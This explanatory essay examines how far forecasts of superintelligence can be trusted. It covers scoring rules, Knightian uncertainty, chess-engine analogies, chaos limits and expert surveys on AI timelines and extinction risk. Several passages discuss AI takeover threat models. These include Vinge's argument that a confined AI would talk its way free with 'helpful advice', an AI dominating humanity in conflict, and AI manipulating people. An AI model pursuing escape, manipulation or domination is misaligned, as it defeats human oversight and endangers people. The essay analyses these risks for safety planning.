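# The limits of forecasting superintelligence, and how error margins should shape safety planning

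## What a forecast of superintelligence claims, and why its errors are large

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers try to forecast when such a system will exist, what it will be able to do, and whether it will lead to catastrophe. They survey experts, run forecasting tournaments, extrapolate trends in computing power, and use theoretical arguments. Governments and AI companies use these forecasts when deciding how much to spend on safety and how soon. As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can't check their forecasts against a real one.

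The definition leaves room for dispute. It excludes programs that beat everyone at one thing, such as AlphaGo at Go, but it doesn't say how to measure "far exceeds" or "the best humans", and people can do more as their tools improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The paper therefore uses a fixed human standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times faster. Even that system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit it.

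### Three questions that people run together

A forecast of superintelligence may concern when it will arrive, what it will be able to do, or whether the outcome will be catastrophic, but a single headline number often blurs the three. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey of experts, asked about them separately. It asked by what year a machine would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. It then asked respondents to assume that such a machine existed and to estimate how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. Under the same assumption, a separate question asked for the probabilities of five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

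A probability of catastrophe depends heavily on whether it assumes that superintelligence arrives. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their probability of a catastrophe from superintelligence that arrives by 2050 is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Two people who quote 10% and 5% may therefore agree about everything and be answering different questions. The date of arrival and the risk after arrival also require different evidence. Trends in computing power are relevant to the date, but provide very little evidence about whether the system would do what its makers want.

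"Arrival" can also refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes society. The review covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across most work, but the same distinctions apply to superintelligence. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

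### Credences and how to score them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Forecasters usually express uncertainty about a date by giving several credences, which define an interval. For example, someone who puts 10% on arrival before 2030 and 90% on arrival before 2070 has an 80% interval of 2030 to 2070. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't be much use.

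Credences often start from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. An insurer pricing fire cover for a brick house counts how often brick houses have burned. The right class is less obvious for the spread of advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues mention two candidates, electricity and ChatGPT. Electricity took two to four decades after its first adoption in American factories to raise productivity across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. The forecaster's choice of class largely determines the forecast, before any other evidence is considered.

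The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A penalty of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2.3% chance, a figure from a real tournament on AI, and the event happens. The penalty is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. If the forecast had been 50%, the penalty would have been 0.25.

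The penalty is evidence against the forecaster only when averaged over many questions, because events with a true chance of 2.3% still happen about once in every 43 tries. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. But the penalty barely distinguishes between small probabilities, and that distinction matters most in forecasts of catastrophe. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, both penalties are almost zero if no disaster comes, and about 0.98 and 0.998 if it does. A very large number of such questions would have to resolve before this tenfold disagreement showed clearly in the scores.

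### Chance, ignorance and the wrong model

Two people can give the same probability for different reasons. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as in the roll of a die that everyone knows is fair. Watching a thousand more rolls won't help anyone predict the next one.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who finds an odd-looking coin, and thinks every possible bias equally likely, should give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, as should someone who knows that their coin is fair. After ten heads in a row, the person with the fair coin should still give 50%. The person with the odd coin should now give 11/12, about 92%, because their first estimate was based on almost no knowledge of the coin.

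Model error is the possibility that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong. For example, a navigation app might predict arrival between 3:10 and 3:20 using a map that still shows a bridge as open when it closed last week. The ten-minute interval allows for traffic and lights but not for a wrong map, and a more precise calculation with the same map would not help. Any margin of error calculated from a model has this gap, since it covers only what can vary inside the model.

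*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty about AI risk as largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and developers build the systems by fitting billions of numbers to data instead of designing parts whose function they understand.

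More data does not always cure a lack of knowledge, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a small example. In one town every result is an independent fair coin flip, while in a second town a single hidden flip fixed every result. An observer who collects data only in the first town will never learn anything about the second, even though one observation in the second town would reveal every result there. Forecasters of superintelligence may be in that position, since all their data comes from systems short of it. They may also be better placed than that, because scaling laws, the regular relations between computing power and model performance, have predicted improvement well over limited ranges, as Genewein and colleagues point out. The data already collected cannot fully show how far beyond those ranges the relations hold, which is a question about model error.

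### Where the errors come from

Much of the error comes from having no past instance of superintelligence. Forecasters can't calculate how often it occurs, so they have to borrow every reference class from something else. They also can't build a track record on the question itself, because a forecast about 2050 doesn't resolve until 2050, and very few long-range questions about AI have resolved so far. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. They add that nobody has the data to say whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject deserves more weight here than the forecasting skill of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

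Varying definitions add another kind of error. Forecasters have used targets as different as doing most professions as well as a typical human, matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even with a fixed target, progress is hard to measure because AI abilities are uneven. A system that beats people in 80% of domains might be close to the target or far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains.

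Compound growth also magnifies small errors. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of "effective compute", a measure that combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, by multiplying 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 and rounding the result down to 10. The 3 is for algorithmic efficiency, but they also cite an estimate of 6. Using 6 would double the yearly growth factor, which would make the forecast for ten years ahead 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times larger.

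The problem gets worse if AI speeds up its own development, because the growth rate then rises with the level already reached. In a simplified example, two quantities that start at 1 and grow continuously at constant rates of 10% and 12% a year reach about 2.2 and 2.6 after eight years. If the rates start at 10% and 12% but rise in proportion to the quantities, the quantities reach 5 and 25. This second kind of growth, called hyperbolic, would become infinite after 10 years and about 8.3 years respectively. Real systems run into limits well before that, but no one knows where the limits on automated AI research lie. Two forecasters whose measurements of today's progress nearly agree can therefore differ enormously about the next decade, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that a mean or median forecast is very informative for a decision-maker under such conditions.

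Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady pace became a plan for the semiconductor industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of early superintelligence may attract money and talent that bring it closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Forecasters also influence one another. Those who read each other's work and rely on the same few models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

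Finally, AI companies keep much of the best evidence private. The most informative sign of self-acceleration would be the share of a laboratory's research that AI already does, but the records needed to measure it, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, are proprietary. Outsiders must also infer the leading laboratories' gains in algorithmic efficiency from indirect public data. More study by outsiders will not remove this uncertainty unless the companies disclose more.

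### Whether a number means anything here

Given all this, one might refuse to state a probability at all, and the classic grounds for doing so come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Knight argued that a firm that knows the odds of loss across many ventures can treat the losses as a fixed cost, much as an insurer does, but no one can pool superintelligences in that way.

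Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, reply that a person who must act still reveals some probability by what they choose. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $200 billion. A government that cares only about expected cost and declines to pay is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 0.5%. Saying "we cannot know" does not let the government avoid the choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

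Knight conceded much of this. He wrote that in a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty can be measured makes no difference to how a person acts. He thought such cases were rare, because gains and losses partly cancel over a lifetime of decisions, but he made an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Risking a catastrophe that would end civilisation looks a lot like that exception. His book therefore gives less support than it first seems to for declining to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe.

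The Bayesian reply also has a weakness, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg exposed in 1961 with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is likelier than blue, and the second implies that blue is likelier than red. No single probability fits both choices, so at least some behaviour does not reveal one. It is unsettled how much this proves, because some experiments find the pattern rarer than its fame suggests, and people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

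Those who think the choices are reasonable propose representing belief by a set of probabilities, which for the urn would be exactly 1/3 for red and anything from 0 to 2/3 for blue. This describes more faithfully what someone knows about the urn, and perhaps about superintelligence, but it can leave a decision unsettled. If the probabilities for a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 20%, and a precaution is worth taking at anything above 0.5%, then it is worth taking at some probabilities in the set but not at others. The decision-maker needs a further rule, such as planning for the highest probability in the set, and must justify that rule separately.

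## What a chess engine shows about predicting a smarter agent

Some writers doubt that anyone can foresee what happens after a superintelligence arrives. The best-known statement of this view is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge had earlier tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied by letter, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes the letter and explains that anyone who could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do could do the same, and would then be just as smart.

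Vinge did not follow his own rule strictly. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that competition between countries would defeat any ban. He also argued that nobody could keep such a system locked up, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Vinge did not say what the advice would be, and his prediction doesn't depend on it.

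### Unpredictable moves and a predictable winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use the same kind of reasoning. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they imagine a match against Stockfish, a free chess program that is stronger than any human. They couldn't predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

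This sounds paradoxical, since the moves determine the result of a chess game. *Vingean uncertainty* resolves the paradox with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer gives every legal move a probability. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations of both players on any single turn, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer is confident about the result because they know how Deep Blue chooses its moves, which the move-by-move probabilities don't include.

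Chess players can put numbers on this confidence with the Elo rating system. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program at about 3700 and the human record at 2882. That gap of 818 points gives an expected score of 0.991, which could mean 98 or 99 wins and a draw or two in every hundred games. The same essay argues that Stockfish does not understand every position better than every human does. It wins anyway, so an agent can be beatable in places and still be a safe bet overall.

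The 818-point gap is uncertain because Elo ratings compare players within one pool, and engines earn theirs mostly against other engines. But if the true gap were 300 points smaller, the engine's expected score would still be 0.95. The forecast of the winner is therefore reliable even with a large error in its main input, unlike forecasts based on compound growth.

Extreme probabilities are much less robust. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an amateur rated about 1100 whose chance against Stockfish 14 is 1 in 1.3 million according to the formula. The amateur thought the real chance was even lower, about the same as that of stumbling on a bug in the program. But failures outside the model can be far more common. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 38 games between human players and handicapped versions of Leela, another very strong engine.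 One game ended in a draw because the engine's computer crashed.

### What the inference needs

We can forecast that Stockfish will win only because we know its goal and the rules, the players' aims conflict, and skill decides the result. These four conditions might not all hold for a superintelligence.

Stockfish's programmers chose its goal, but nobody could read a superintelligence's goal off its design if its developers trained it as they train current AI models. Without knowing the goal, people could forecast only that the system will get what it aims at, which does not tell them whether they will survive. Yudkowsky and others fill part of this gap with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require the same means, such as energy and materials. *Vingean uncertainty* compares this to finding an alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could tell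 that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Instrumental convergence is a reasonable but rough guide to means, and even in chess a slightly wrong idea of the goal leads to wrong forecasts. The Leela versions choose moves as if their opponents were strong enough to score 50% with the handicap, so they often allow an early draw by repetition, which weaker players gladly accept. Someone who knew only that the engine tries to win would have expected fewer draws.

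The rules matter because they limit what skill can achieve. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy. In the real world, nobody has a full list of the legal moves. Arbital gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. An open world probably favours the more capable side, which will find more of the hidden options, but it also allows people to do things that chess forbids, such as cutting off the electricity. Nobody has a record of games played under these rules, so there is no rating gap to put into the formula.

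Chess gives the least support to the condition that the two sides' aims conflict. The rules of chess create that conflict, since only one side can win. But players also use Stockfish to analyse their own games, and then its greater skill helps them. If a superintelligence would win 99% of its real conflicts with humanity, someone who thinks such a conflict has a 30% chance of happening should put the chance of defeat at about 30%. Raising the 99% to 99.99% would hardly change that estimate.

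According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree more about whether this would lead to human extinction.

### How much skill can make up for

The last condition, that skill decides the result, is the only one of the four that anyone can test experimentally, because a chess engine can start with pieces missing. Leela played 31 slow games in Jerusalem without one of its rooks, against players rated 1900 to 2463. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions of the engine, estimates that an even match at that handicap would need an opponent rated about 2400, the level of an international master. If Leela gave up only a knight, an even match would need a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600.

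Leela also performs better against humans in faster games. With about three minutes a side, it started a rook down against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, a performance nearly 600 rating points better than in the slow games. In a later contest, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the engine started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Several grandmasters played fast matches on these terms, and only Jeffery Xiong won, by 20 points to 14.

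A big enough head start therefore beats any amount of skill, but experts misjudged how big it had to be. Kaufman writes that for decades it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. In a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity would start with nearly all the factories, armies and money. That advantage might be comparable to an extra pawn or to two extra queens, and we have no past conflicts of this kind to tell us which. The chess results also come from many games, and players could study their losses before playing again, which people might not be able to do after losing to a superintelligence.

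A near-certain forecast of disaster therefore needs several premises beyond the chess argument. Someone must build the system, its aims must conflict with human survival and not only with human control, its makers must fail to notice and correct the conflict in time, and its advantage in skill must outweigh humanity's head start. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for such premises, but the premises need evidence from outside chess.

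### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Research by AI Impacts points to an opposite limit, on what even a superintelligence could foresee in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simple case in which a ball moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

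Two possible paths of the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points. The surface at those points faces directions that differ by at least d/R radians. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × d apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N.

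Suppose the first error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces it has grown to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. More intelligence wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position much more precisely without making its speed less certain. Even well before that limit, better measurement helps only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about four bounces, and improving the precision a millionfold, to the width of an atom, only extends this to 12.

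The weather is chaotic too. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical averages. Those averages are still informative. In many chaotic systems, a forecaster can predict the statistics long after the details become unpredictable, though in others the statistics also shift unpredictably.

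Chaos is a serious objection to one kind of story about AI, in which the AI makes a tiny change to bring about a distant outcome. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a version in which an isolated AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point the outcome would depend on details too small to measure.

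### Steering without seeing far ahead

Pinball is a counterexample to Heninger's further claim that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the writer Gwern remarks that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, limited mainly by their own fatigue. Heninger had already explained that they do this by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table.

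An agent can also control the chaos directly if it acts often enough. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce to bring it back within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. By the next disk the error would have grown to about half a millimetre, and the player would correct it again. The player could keep the ball near its path indefinitely, despite never being able to predict more than about four bounces without a correction. In general, according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), the controller must be able to influence the same things that the errors affect, and must correct the errors before they grow too large. Fast control systems do this with the turbulent plasma in fusion reactors.

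*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if unpredictable weather and markets made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. AI Impacts does not believe they have, and points out that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

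Chaos still restricts how a superintelligence could act. It would have to keep measuring and correcting whatever it was steering, which would give people more chances to notice and interfere. Chaos may also prevent complete control of individual minds. AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting a brain's chaotic activity grow in under a second, although evidence on how chaotic the whole brain is remains mixed. But a manipulator rarely needs complete control. One reader replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that people already manipulate one another well without simulating anyone's brain.

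Vinge was largely right that people can't predict a smarter agent's actions, but he was too pessimistic about predicting outcomes. If a superintelligence and humanity were in a lasting conflict over something definite, and the system could keep observing and correcting, the best forecast is that it would get its way unless people began with a very large advantage. Nobody could say in advance how or when. A safety plan that depends on guessing the system's exact moves is therefore fragile. Limiting the money, machines and access people give it has a more predictable effect, just as Leela's opponents do better when it starts without a rook than without a knight.

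## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of the question's wording

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined decades of predictions about human-level AI. Of the 95 that gave a date, more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The paper also reported that experts' dates looked much like laypeople's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that comparison to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake. The clustering is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range. In addition, all of them came from people who had chosen to make a prediction, and someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to make one.

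A survey reduces this problem, because the organisers choose whom to ask. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace has since led a larger series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 researchers, or about 15%, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

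### Tasks and occupations

The organisers asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. But the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

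The gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it isn't a fluke of one sample, but Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and after respondents had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or considered adoption despite the instructions.

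The forecasts also moved unevenly over time. For tasks, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved forward to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was launched during the fourteen months between the last two surveys. For occupations, the date went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. The organisers added four publication venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample.

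These dates are not forecasts of superintelligence, which the organisers asked about separately. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

The organisers also worded every question about dates in two ways. They asked half the respondents how many years it would be before the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability wording), and the other half for the chance of the same milestone within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-year wording). Someone with a settled view should give answers that lie on the same curve either way.

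The two groups' answers implied different forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw medians for the task question. When respondents were given a 50% probability and asked how many years it would take to reach it, the median answer was 20 years. When they were given 20 years and asked for the probability, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only for 40 years.

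The organisers' pooled figures show the same twofold difference, with a 50% chance after 34 years when the question specified fixed years and after 17 under the other wording. Respondents also gave later dates when asked about fixed years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, is therefore a compromise between two groups that gave different answers. Adamczewski says a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable.

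### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent supplied only three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points to get an implied probability for every year, then averaged these probabilities across respondents. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The curves were gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through three given points. As a result, they misrepresent some respondents. For example, one person gave a 90% chance after 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the pooled forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched all three points.

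The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose three people put the chance of a milestone by 2050 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32%, but the median is 5%. In the survey, a minority who gave high probabilities raised the mean for the early years in the same way, while a minority who gave almost no chance lowered it for the later years. The median curve therefore starts to rise later but reaches high probabilities sooner.

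Other methods also have problems. The mean is barely affected by the difference between 1% and 0.1%. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%, and if the second says 0.1% instead, it falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds reflects this tenfold difference, falling from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% forces the geometric mean to the same extreme, and many respondents gave such answers. Averaging answers given in years is even worse. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

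Adamczewski prefers to combine the task and occupation questions and take the median. The table compares the result with the original method.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All three rows come from the same survey, yet their dates for an 80% chance differ by more than seven centuries. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the last row is not a correction of the others. Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for a 50% chance on occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.

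Even perfect pooling would hide how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. The organisers' charts show a much narrower 95% confidence band around the pooled forecast. That band measures how precisely they know the average opinion, so it would shrink if they surveyed more people, even if those people disagreed just as much.

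Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### The forecast for mathematics

One of the survey's long-range forecasts can already be compared with what happened. It concerned when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2023 the pooled answer was 27 years, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. In the December 2024 round, which included more than 1,000 researchers, the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution, with a computer-checked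 proof, to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (reported that month by Live Science in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*). That was less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

A single early success can't prove that the forecasts were badly calibrated. A median of 2054 means a 50% chance of success before then, which may have included some chance of success in 2026. But the researchers placed this task last of the 39, so they seem to have misjudged which abilities would be hard for AI as well as how fast it would improve. Todd, who follows AI progress closely, made a similar mistake in giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

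Moving every date forward by 28 years would be too simple a correction, because the 2047 forecast is for machines that can do *every* task. It therefore depends on the last task to be automated, and a breakthrough in mathematics is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to wire a house. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Four questions about extinction

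The organisers asked all respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also asked each respondent one question chosen at random from three that were more direct. The table shows the results for 2023.

| Question | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
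| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming such machines exist | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same harm | 10% | 51% |

The answers are much more consistent than those about dates, but not perfectly so. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet it received the higher median. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, since different people answered the two questions. A specific story may also make a disaster easier to imagine.

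Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks, found a much larger effect of wording when they surveyed college graduates. They gave some of the graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. Perhaps many AI researchers who answer 5% have a tiny probability in mind.

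In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace doubts this. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere but the ones near 5% were mistakes. Respondents who had thought most about the subject, and had presumably seen more examples of small probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good reasons to think that the respondents meant what they wrote, although they don't show that 5% is accurate.

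Grace concedes that headlines about a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Three of the questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some written comments suggest that respondents were thinking of disasters that people would survive.

### Who answers the survey

Critics have also objected to the choice of respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concern that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

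Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, so the results could differ greatly from the views of the whole group. Among those who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. If we assume nothing about the 85% who did not take part, the true share among all the researchers invited could be as low as 7% (0.15 × 47%) or as high as 92% (that 7% plus the missing 85%). A larger survey with the same response rate would have the same problem, so the organisers need other evidence that the respondents were typical.

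AI Impacts offers several pieces of evidence on whether the choice to take part skewed the survey's results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most respondents received $50. People who opened the survey could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who saw questions left without answering, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, and they gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower participation would have reduced the overall estimate.

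The best evidence that activists didn't skew the result comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Activists would have thought about the subject a great deal, so they can't have produced that figure. However, if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, their answer probably owes little to their expertise.

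Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to work on it. Changing the invitation would not remove such a bias. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

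Self-selected groups with an interest in the risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk at one summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times the AI researchers' figure, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033, also much sooner than the AI researchers'.

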